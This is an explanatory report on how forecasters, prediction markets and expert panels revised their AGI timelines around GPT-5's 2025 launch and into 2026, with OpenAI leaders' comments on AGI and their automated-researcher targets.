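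When Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029, he wrote that he had talked to Greenblatt about timelines the day before and agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's post, though his own numbers differed. He did not name GPT-5, so it was an indirect cause, to the extent that it was one of Greenblatt's reasons. In November he gave a broader reason: events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. His median had moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, so a delay of a year and a half is small by comparison.

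Kokotajlo and Greenblatt agreed on the trend but disagreed about whether it would speed up. Kokotajlo gave about a 35 per cent chance that doublings would average 85 days, half of Greenblatt's 170, until AI could do month-long tasks reliably. Greenblatt gave 10 to 15 per cent. At 85 days per doubling, the August 2029 date in the table becomes August 2027. Greenblatt argued that a plain exponential still fitted the data well and that, even for people, the skills needed for a day's or a week's work are not enough for a project of several months. He also saw a larger gap than Kokotajlo did between passing a benchmark of month-long tasks and replacing research engineers.

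Lifland's case is simpler, because his first delay came in July, before the launch. He attributed it to corrections to the group's forecasting model and to "downlift", or evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down. His move to 2035 in November followed early results from a new model. The earlier model had not accounted for improvements becoming harder to find as AI advances, which may mean that AI assistance only keeps research at its old speed. Wiblin (2026) describes this factor in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* and says that adding it pushed the group's dates back by one to two years. Lifland's two revisions, one on either side of GPT-5's release, delayed his median by four years in total, and he attributed none of that delay to GPT-5.

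News coverage made these changes look bigger than they were. The AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian and other outlets had compared the year its authors once thought most likely with dates from their new model, or had presented Lifland's settings in that model as Kokotajlo's view. Neither man's median forecast was 2027 when *AI 2027* came out.

### Wildeford's unchanged median

Peter Wildeford, who writes a newsletter on AI forecasting, reached the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* (2025), he kept his median date for AGI at 2033 and wrote that the model was no reason to lengthen or shorten timelines. He had also forecast that METR's result would be 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90 per cent range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and the actual figure fell well inside that range.

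He did firmly conclude that GPT-5 was evidence against a very fast takeoff from reinforcement learning. After OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some people thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might produce extremely fast progress during 2025. If that had been true, he wrote, "GPT-5 should have leapt". Greenblatt, who had also predicted a horizon a little under three hours, drew the same inference and lowered his probabilities. The most likely reason Greenblatt lowered his more is that he had begun the year giving a very fast takeoff more weight.

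A reader of Wildeford's newsletter suggested that even a result exactly on trend should change a median slightly. Most forecasts of AGI have a long tail of late dates, which puts the mean later than the median. Evidence that confirms a trend narrows the range of possible dates, and if the mean stays the same, the median moves later. For example, if the waiting time is lognormal with a median of 7.5 years and a spread (the standard deviation of its logarithm) of 0.8, the mean is 10.3 years. Reducing the spread to 0.7 with the same mean raises the median to 8.1 years, a delay of about seven months. The reader thought the real effect might be very small, and Wildeford, who gave his forecast only to the year, could easily have left it out.

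| Forecaster | What he forecast | Before the launch | After the launch | GPT-5 as a stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% (January 2025) | 15% (August 2025) | Yes, with the rest of 2025 |
| Kokotajlo | AGI, median | 2028 (April 2025) | End of 2029 (August 2025) | Not directly; he endorsed Greenblatt's post |
| Lifland | AGI, median | 2033 (July 2025) | 2035 (November 2025) | No |
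| Wildeford | AGI, median | 2033 | 2033 (August 2025) | Yes, as a reason to change nothing |

### Other reasons people gave in late 2025

In January 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, tried to explain why so many people in AI had lengthened their timelines in the second half of 2025. He did not list GPT-5 among the causes. He mentioned it when rejecting a separate view, common among journalists and academics, that the model was a massive failure and AI progress had more or less stopped.

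He gave most weight to reasoning models' failure to generalise. Researchers had hoped that training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also make models better at messier tasks such as booking a flight or organising an event. By late 2025 this had mostly not happened. A senior employee of an AI company told him that this failure had lengthened the employee's timeline, since such generalisation had been one plausible route to sudden gains.

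Wiblin's other main reason was the computing power that further progress would require. He cited work by the philosopher Toby Ord that attributed more than two-thirds of reasoning models' improvement to letting them think for longer. Developers could increase thinking time from almost none to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to repeat that increase for ordinary use. Ord also estimated that reinforcement learning might use compute only a millionth as efficiently as pre-training, because a model often produces hundreds of pages of reasoning and learns only whether the final answer was right.

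These arguments concern the method behind GPT-5 and its competitors, so someone could have accepted them without having any opinion of GPT-5. Wiblin was not very confident in them, since companies had always found something else to scale up when one approach ran out. By July he had changed his view of the cost argument. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he listed among the year's evidence that scaling up thinking time "wasn't as big as believed".

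### Greenblatt's return to his January figure

In late 2025 Greenblatt was still sceptical of the shortest timelines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he expected it to be clear by mid-2027 that Anthropic's prediction was wrong. He thought AI might by then make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast.

In February 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 (equivalently, the start of 2029) from about 15 per cent to a little under 30, giving 26 per cent as a more exact figure. This undid his August cut and returned his estimate to about the 25 per cent he had given fifteen months earlier, even though the deadline was now much closer.

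Newer models were part of the reason. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above his expectations, and Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again. He also expected developers to use much more training compute in 2026, mostly for pre-training, with large returns. This reversed one of his impressions from 2025.

His own experiments also influenced his forecast. He had written a program that coordinates several AI agents, and he used it on two software projects that he thought would take people between three and 30 years of labour. After an hour or two of instructions from him, the agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. They could do this because such software is easy to check. The AI writes a set of tests, tries to pass them and corrects its mistakes, so one bad decision rarely ruins the project. He had previously expected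 AI's 50% horizon on tasks like these to be only about four times its horizon on METR's tests. He now thought the ratio was around 20, and possibly well above 100.

The same experiments show why he stayed below 30 per cent. On a difficult AI research problem, the agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were bad at finding ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. AI research usually needs either expensive experiments or good judgement, and he thought models' judgement was improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out instructions.

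His median for what he called AI R&D parity was early 2031. A company reaches this point when it would rather dismiss everyone working on AI research than go back to the AI of 2020. Ajeya Cotra, who had proposed this kind of milestone, had a median of early 2030. Parity is a weaker condition than full automation, so his 2031 date is not directly comparable with the date for full automation he implied in August 2025, which was some time after the start of 2033.

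In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader questioned the size of Greenblatt's shift. The reader calculated that a doubling time of 125 days put reliable month-long tasks in February 2029, only about six months earlier than in the August post, yet Greenblatt had moved his median for full automation by about two years. Greenblatt answered that he now expected faster progress, more help from AI in research, and an earlier start to faster-than-exponential growth in horizons. Most of his change in 2026 therefore depended on developments after or on top of the trend, for which METR's measurements gave him the least evidence. He admitted that his views were not very stable on reflection, and he had lengthened his dates moderately in the week before he published.

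### The AI Futures Project in 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland also shortened their timelines that spring. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, to about mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and about mid-2033 for Lifland. Lifland's date was back to what it had been in July 2025, just before GPT-5. Kokotajlo's was slightly earlier than the one he gave that August, but later than his April 2025 median.

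Kokotajlo and Lifland had adopted METR's newer task suite, on which time horizons grow faster, and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They had previously put the current doubling time at 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now put it at four and Lifland at 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. Dividing the target by three removes about 1.6 doublings, which take a little over six months at four months each. About a third of his 18-month revision therefore came from his judgement of the capability required, which he could not have derived from the trend.

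In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published another revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in which its forecasters conceded that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

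The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain above normal speed, uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This gives a date of about May 2028, very close to his April median.

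The result depends heavily on present uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at about 4 in an internal survey that April, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of METR's results in a study of programmers, as roughly a lower bound, which gives a date of spring 2030. He thought the survey was probably biased upwards. METR thought its own figures were biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study.

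Forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing their estimates, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results beforehand, and they acknowledged that their existing views might have influenced their choices. Their timelines became slightly shorter overall. Their co-author Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent.

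The group also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Some members had already been assuming this and others had not thought much about it, so the clarification may explain a small part of any difference from their 2025 dates.

Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland did not reach their dates independently. Lifland's arguments helped move Kokotajlo to 2028 in early 2025, and Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. In 2026 Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for uplift partly out of deference to the other two, and the AI Futures Project lists Greenblatt as a co-author of its July policy plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. All three lengthened their timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026 partly in response to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three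 independent judgements would be.

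## Forecasting platforms and expert panels

Forecasting websites and surveys gather answers from hundreds of people rather than a few specialists, and a few did so both before and after GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025. The best known is Metaculus, where more than 1,600 people had forecast each of two AI milestones by that date.

### How Metaculus arrives at a date

A forecaster on Metaculus spreads probability over a range of dates and can revise the forecast at any time. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Unlike traders in a prediction market, forecasters do not buy or sell anything. They earn a score after the event happens, which for AGI may take many years.

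Because of the weighting, a small number of active users can move the date. As a rule of thumb, a question with *n* forecasters needs about √*n* new forecasts before its median changes substantially. The question on general AI had 1,741 forecasters in August 2025, so it needed about 42 new forecasts.

### What the two questions require

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires one system to pass four tests. It must pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that it is human, and score 90 per cent on a test of ambiguous sentences that take common sense to interpret. It must also match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, and explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Metaculus accepts either a demonstration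 or a credible statement from the developers. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, answer exam questions across many academic subjects, solve job-interview programming problems, and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that uses the site's own currency, copies these criteria.

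By 2025 language models already did well on the exams, and the launch of GPT-5 provided almost no evidence about Atari games or robot hands. A forecaster could have been very disappointed by the model and still had little reason to change either date, so changes in these medians are a rough measure of what people thought about GPT-5.

### The medians from December 2024 to July 2026

The following medians come from dated copies of the question pages, except the January 2026 figure, which comes from 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), the written version of Wiblin's January episode.

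| Date of reading | First general AI system | First weakly general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | January 2032 | |
| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | |
| 18 July 2025 | | May 2027 |
| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | |
| 31 August 2025 | | April 2027 |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2027 |
| 4 November 2025 | June 2033 | November 2027 |
| 29 January 2026 | November 2033 | |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | August 2028 |

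Both medians were later in November 2025 than in August, which is consistent with GPT-5 having lengthened timelines. But the median for general AI had already moved 27 months later between February and 9 August 2025, a period that ended two days after the launch. 80,000 Hours puts this median at July 2031 at the start of 2025. From that starting point, it moved 12 months later by 9 August and another 16 months later by late January 2026.

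### Did the launch move them?

If the launch changed people's forecasts, most of the shift in the median should have come in the days after 7 August. The shift should also have been larger than usual for a period of that length, and should have come when nothing else could explain it.

The weakly general question comes closest to showing whether forecasts shifted because of the launch, since it has readings from before and after it. Between 18 July and 31 August the median date moved 13 days earlier, while the dates by which forecasters saw a 25 per cent and a 75 per cent chance moved 12 and 27 days later. Metaculus gained only 11 forecasters in those six weeks, so newcomers probably did not hide a change of mind among existing forecasters. By 30 October the median had moved to a date six months later, but this shift began at least three weeks after the launch, when the broken router and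 the petition for GPT-4o were no longer news.

The median forecast for general AI shifted to a date 11 months later between 9 August, the first reading after the launch, and 30 October, the next. These readings cannot show whether the shift happened in one week of August or steadily over the autumn, but they can show whether its size was unusual.

| Period | Days | Change in the median for general AI | Change per 30 days |
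|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 to 22 February 2025 | 62 | 21 months earlier | 10 months earlier |
| 22 February to 9 August 2025 | 168 | 27 months later | 5 months later |
| 9 August to 30 October 2025 | 82 | 11 months later | 4 months later |
| 30 October 2025 to 29 January 2026 | 91 | 5 months later | 2 months later |
| 29 January to 26 July 2026 | 178 | 13 months earlier | 2 months earlier |

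The median changed about as fast after the launch as before it, and less than half as fast as in early 2025. A possible objection in favor of a launch effect is that February 2025 was an unusually optimistic moment. Measured from December 2024, the median had moved only about six months later by 9 August, so it sped up considerably after that. There are too few readings to tell which starting point is fairer, but the early 2025 swing alone makes it hard to call a change of 11 months exceptional.

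The Metaculus median has kept moving by large amounts. At some point after mid-May 2026, the median forecast was November 2030 for general AI and September 2027 for weakly general AI. The general AI date is almost two years earlier than the one forecast on 26 July, and the two forecasts were probably made no more than about three months apart.

Part of the movement in the median may come from changes in who was forecasting. The general question on Metaculus had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and 1,741 by 9 August. Because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, those 242 newcomers could have moved the median a long way even if no existing forecaster changed their mind. The median does not show how much of the movement came from newcomers and how much from revised forecasts. Many of the newcomers may have joined because of *AI 2027*, which came out in April.

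People also update slowly, which weakens the case that the launch had no effect. Wiblin recalls that programmers became enthusiastic about AI agents in December 2025, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, but the median forecast for general AI was still moving later at the end of January. If Metaculus forecasters took months to respond to good news in the winter, they could also have taken months to respond to GPT-5, so the lack of much movement in late August is weaker evidence. The release was also hardly a surprise, so some people may have revised their AGI dates beforehand, for instance when Altman asked for accurate expectations in July.

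A slow reaction to GPT-5 is hard to tell apart from a reaction to something else. Wiblin says that interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dominated discussion within the industry that October. Patel's guests argued that AI could not do significant jobs without continual learning, far greater reliability or some other major change. In the same month, Karpathy said it would take a decade to make AI agents work. These arguments were about the general approach to building AI, and people could find them convincing whatever they thought of GPT-5. OpenAI also released a coding version of GPT-5 in September, which may have moved some forecasts toward earlier dates.

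A median forecast moves later as dates pass without the event happening. In July 2025 the forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 28 December, and it did not. If they had removed the dates that had passed and kept the rest of their forecast in proportion, their new median would have been the date by which they had originally given a 62.5 per cent chance of arrival. That date is around the middle of 2028, close to the July 2026 median of August 2028, so the whole delay could have happened without any bad news about AI.

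The evidence suggests that forecasts on the weakly general AI question did not react sharply to the launch. GPT-5 may have contributed to the shift toward later forecasts for general AI that autumn, but the readings are too far apart, and the other explanations too plausible, to say how much.

### Markets on GPT-5 and AGI

Metaculus and Manifold both hosted questions on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI. The Metaculus question covered the 30 days after release, drew 121 forecasters and resolved as No. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI* (2025) drew 16 traders, the most successful of whom made a profit of 15 units of the site's currency, and resolved as No on 8 August. These questions are some evidence that people took the idea seriously, but the Manifold market was so small, with so little at stake, that it is weak evidence of how many did.

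Forecasts of a weaker milestone are a better guide to the mood before the launch. On 15 March 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* gave it a 29 per cent chance, and Metaculus forecasters gave a similar 25 per cent in July. The Manifold market was to resolve on whether industry experts agreed that the milestone had been reached, a looser standard than a fixed list of tests. One trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement that a single system do everything. These odds were far below the certainty that some headlines attributed to the field, but they are consistent with many people having been disappointed in August.

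Manifold's copy of the general AI question was too thinly traded to show whether GPT-5 had changed people's minds. Its expected year was 2036.04 on both 7 April and 15 December 2025. Only 23 people had traded on it, and the total amount traded was the same on both dates, so apparently nobody had placed a bet in between.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel avoids the problem of changing membership because it can compare the same people's answers over time. It surveys computer scientists, economists, AI industry workers, staff at policy think tanks, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

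The institute sent the panel its first questions between June and August 2025. One used a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and agriculture is at level 9. The institute asked panelists to estimate the chance that AI would reach each level by 2040, and repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

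The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38 to 53 per cent.

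These changes are modest. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15 per cent moved up by more than one level and 11 per cent moved down by more than one. But the overall shift was upward, and a lasting loss of confidence after GPT-5 would have lowered the answers. The question was about impact, not dates, although anyone who had pushed AGI back by several years would normally expect less impact by a fixed year such as 2040.

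The panel's surveys cannot isolate the effect of the launch either, because they were nine months apart and new models came out that winter and spring. Some panelists may also have answered the first survey after the 7 August launch. With only two surveys, a dip in the autumn followed by a larger rise would look the same as a steady rise.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September, just after the launch, when the argument about AI hitting a wall was at its height. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. That forecast is hard to reconcile with a belief that progress had stopped. But there is no answer from July to compare it with, so the survey cannot show whether the estimate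 was higher before the launch.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the experts disagreed widely and that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Most panelists had therefore never held the expectations that GPT-5 is supposed to have disappointed. In spring 2026 the median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI had to outperform nine in ten professionals on almost all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. No equivalent forecast exists from before the launch, and the 2050 date is not comparable with the Metaculus medians.

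### What short-timeline forecasters expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants, most of whom had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. Almost three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

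This group was especially likely to find 2025 disappointing. The starting scores in the table for SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and RE-Bench include o3, which OpenAI announced as the survey was starting.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
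| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Forecasters overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified and greatly underestimated the score on Cybench. Some had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking. Forecasters also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

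Respondents expected about three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's top problem as actually did. Actual revenue was almost twice the forecast, the error that struck Epoch AI most. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that even with the right figure, about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents assumed would have given only $19.2 billion.

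In August, GPT-5 scored 26.3 per cent on FrontierMath and 74.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, both well short of the survey's year-end forecasts. Someone checking the survey that month might reasonably have thought its respondents had been too optimistic. By December, other models had closed the gap on FrontierMath and about half of the gap on SWE-bench Verified. The survey's final scores therefore reflect progress across all of 2025, and GPT-5 accounts for only part of that progress.

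They are also a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that people can have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards such machines. It cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. He and Lifland disagree mainly about what a high score implies, so GPT-5's scores could have matched both men's forecasts without narrowing the gap between their timelines.

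## How OpenAI's leaders described progress afterwards

OpenAI's leaders knew more about the company's unreleased models than any panel of forecasters, and had more to gain from promoting them. In the weeks after GPT-5's launch, they mostly defended the model and argued about what AGI means. In October 2025 they set two research goals with target dates, so outsiders could later check whether OpenAI had met them.

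### Altman on the word "AGI"

In launch week an interviewer on CNBC's *Squawk Box* asked Altman whether GPT-5 brought the world closer to AGI. He replied that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to the CNBC article that Newsio (2025) reprints, because different companies and people defined it differently. He said one definition was AI that does "a significant amount of the work in the world", but that the nature of work keeps changing. He thought none of this really mattered, because people would rely on the "continuing exponential of model capability" for more and more things. CNBC also reported that he still expected AI to make important breakthroughs in particular fields, such as new mathematical theorems, within about two years.

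An exponential describes how fast models improve, but forecasting AGI also requires an estimate of how far they have to go, which Altman did not give. His answer is consistent with AGI arriving in 2030 or in 2045.

He had made the same argument in June 2025, two months before the launch, at a conference held by the data company Snowflake. He said that "mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter" and that the same person often defines the term in different ways (AI Magazine, 2025). He expected the pace of progress of the previous five years to continue for at least five more. Whether people declared AGI in 2026 or 2028 mattered far less to him than "this one long, beautiful, shockingly smooth exponential" (AI Magazine, 2025).

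OpenAI had an alternative to the word "AGI", a scale of five levels of progress towards it, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024 and Fortune (2024) summarises. Chatbots are Level 1, and systems that solve problems as well as people are Level 2. Level 3 systems take actions, Level 4 systems help with invention, and a Level 5 system can do the work of an entire organisation. Altman told a symposium that November that OpenAI now tried to talk about levels, because asking whether something is or is not AGI had become "too coarse". The levels make the order of events clearer, but they have no dates, so they were no more helpful than the exponential for forecasting when Level 5 would arrive.

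### The dinner on 14 August

A week after the launch, OpenAI invited ten reporters to dinner in San Francisco with Altman, Lightcap and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* welcomes the chance to question a chief executive on the record but says the company was clearly doing damage control. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, gives Altman's best-known line of the evening as "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout". Platformer's version differs slightly because the restaurant was loud and its reporter worked from handwritten notes. In both versions Altman apologised for the rollout, in which OpenAI had moved hundreds of millions of people to a new model in one day, but did not concede that the model itself was disappointing.

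Sam Altman said OpenAI had better models than GPT-5, but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity". He gave the same shortage of computing power as his reason for not building another giant model. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) reported that most of the capacity OpenAI was adding would go to inference, meaning running models for users. Altman claimed that OpenAI already made money on inference and would be "a very profitable company" if it did not have to pay for training.

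Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model, but attributes this to new post-training methods that were not ready for a model as large as GPT-4.5, whereas Altman emphasised the cost of serving a large model. Both explanations may be true, but they have different implications for timelines. More data centres would relieve a shortage of serving capacity fairly predictably, and until then OpenAI would be able to do more than the public saw. Improving the post-training methods would take research, which is harder to schedule.

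Altman rejected the idea that AI was hitting a wall. He said models were still improving fast but had "already saturated the chat use case", citing their ability to pass the Turing test. If he was right, ordinary users had become poor judges of progress, because they mostly used AI for chat, which had stopped improving. That conclusion suited OpenAI, whose users were complaining, and it does not explain why so many of them thought GPT-5 was worse at writing. METR's measurements are better evidence of rapid improvement, since OpenAI did not produce them.

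Altman pointed to two signs that the launch had gone better than it looked. Scientists were reporting that they could finally do real research with GPT-5, and traffic from developers had doubled, perhaps because the model was cheap. He also predicted that OpenAI's next big model would take less time than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. He gave no date, but OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about 13 months after GPT-5, compared with 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

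### Pachocki and Brockman, 15 August

The day after the dinner, OpenAI released an episode of its own podcast, *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (Pachocki, 2025), with Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, and Szymon Sidor, a researcher. Pachocki explained the trouble with the word "AGI" better than Altman had. He said that a few years earlier, holding a natural conversation, solving mathematical problems and doing research had all seemed to belong to the same distant goal, but they had turned out to be quite distinct abilities, and AI had acquired the first two without the third. Sidor recalled that he and Pachocki had once considered defining AGI as the ability to solve every problem on the mathematics olympiad. By August 2025 an OpenAI model had solved five of the six problems, and Pachocki was looking for a different measure.

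Pachocki also said that models had reached human level on many standard benchmarks, which left little to measure. Developers had also learned to train particular abilities efficiently, so a model could be far better at mathematics than at writing, and its mathematics score no longer indicated its general intelligence. This is a good reason for caution about OpenAI's launch results, which prominently featured mathematics and coding tests. Pachocki preferred to ask how much AI could contribute to new discoveries. He called an automated researcher a priority for OpenAI and thought that a computer able to produce fundamentally new ideas was "not that far away", but he did not suggest a year.

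Sidor made a bolder prediction with less support. He had seen headlines putting AI's economic impact at only about 3 per cent, and saw no reason not to expect 10 per cent in a year and 20 per cent in two. He argued that the figure would have been close to zero ten years earlier, when his own software labelled the sentence "this movie is not bad" as negative. That is a great deal of progress over a decade, but it does not imply that the figure will triple in the next year.

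Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, appeared the same day on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers. In *Greg Brockman on OpenAI's Road to AGI*, he discussed why reinforcement learning was still scaling and how OpenAI planned to reach AGI. Altman was still using the term AGI in October, when he told Stratechery that OpenAI was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence" (*An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*). The following year, Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models coming this year" (Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*).

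### An intern by September 2026, a researcher by March 2028

In a livestream about OpenAI's new corporate structure on 28 October 2025, Pachocki announced two internal goals. By September 2026, OpenAI wanted AI "research interns" that could meaningfully speed up its researchers by using a lot of computing power. By March 2028, it wanted an automated AI researcher that could carry out larger research projects on its own (Altman, Pachocki and Zaremba (2025), in *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A*). Pachocki said the automated researcher was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

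The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes the target as OpenAI's first official timeline for AI research. The ambition predated the timeline. The Information noted that companies like OpenAI had long treated AI that improves itself as a "holy grail", and Pachocki had named the automated researcher as a priority ten weeks earlier.

Both men hedged these goals heavily. Pachocki said they "absolutely may be quite wrong" about the dates. Altman called both goals plausible but added that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". The company uses these targets to plan, and a target can be worth setting even if the chance of meeting it is well below half. Greenblatt's estimate of a 15 per cent chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 therefore does not directly contradict the 2028 goal, especially as Pachocki described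 something weaker than full automation. A system could deliver large projects by itself while people still did other parts of the research.

When a viewer asked when AGI would happen, Pachocki answered that people would look back on these years as the period of transition. He no longer thought of AGI as a single point in time. Milestones such as beating people at chess and Go, using natural language and solving mathematical problems now seemed to him to show roughly how many years remained, and they were coming closer together. Altman said that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that it was more useful to define an automated researcher and set a date for it than to find a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone. This was more useful to forecasters than his August answer, because they can check whether a named capability has appeared by its deadline.

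Pachocki supported the dates by saying that current models had a time horizon of about five hours, meaning that they could do tasks that take people that long. He cited their results in contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. METR had put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Contest problems are self-contained and have checkable answers, which suits models far better than most work does, so METR's figure is safer to extrapolate. Pachocki also expected large gains from letting models think for longer, and said it would be reasonable to devote whole data centres to problems as important as scientific breakthroughs. Ord's argument about the chip shortage applies less to this plan than to ordinary use, because a laboratory needs to answer only a few such questions.

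Viewers also asked how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones. Pachocki said the company had not been "withholding something extremely crazy". Altman said it had many separate pieces that it expected to combine into something impressive within a year. At the August dinner, he had said that OpenAI had better models it could not offer. That is consistent with Pachocki's answer if those models were only moderately better, which would weaken the argument that GPT-5 was a poor guide to progress because OpenAI was hiding something much stronger.

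The leaders' statements about chat showed a similar tension. Two months after calling chat saturated, Altman promised models "much much better" than GPT-4.5 at writing, and Pachocki expected them the following year. Altman also told viewers that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o, though he would not promise to keep it forever. OpenAI retired it three and a half months later.

Near the end, a viewer asked when GPT-6 would come out. Pachocki said the company had tied its releases closely to its research on new models with GPT-3 and GPT-4, but no longer did. Altman said he did not know when OpenAI would use the name, but he expected "huge steps forward" within six months. After that, a whole number in a model's name was an even weaker indicator of training compute than it had been with GPT-5.

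### "Whooshing by"

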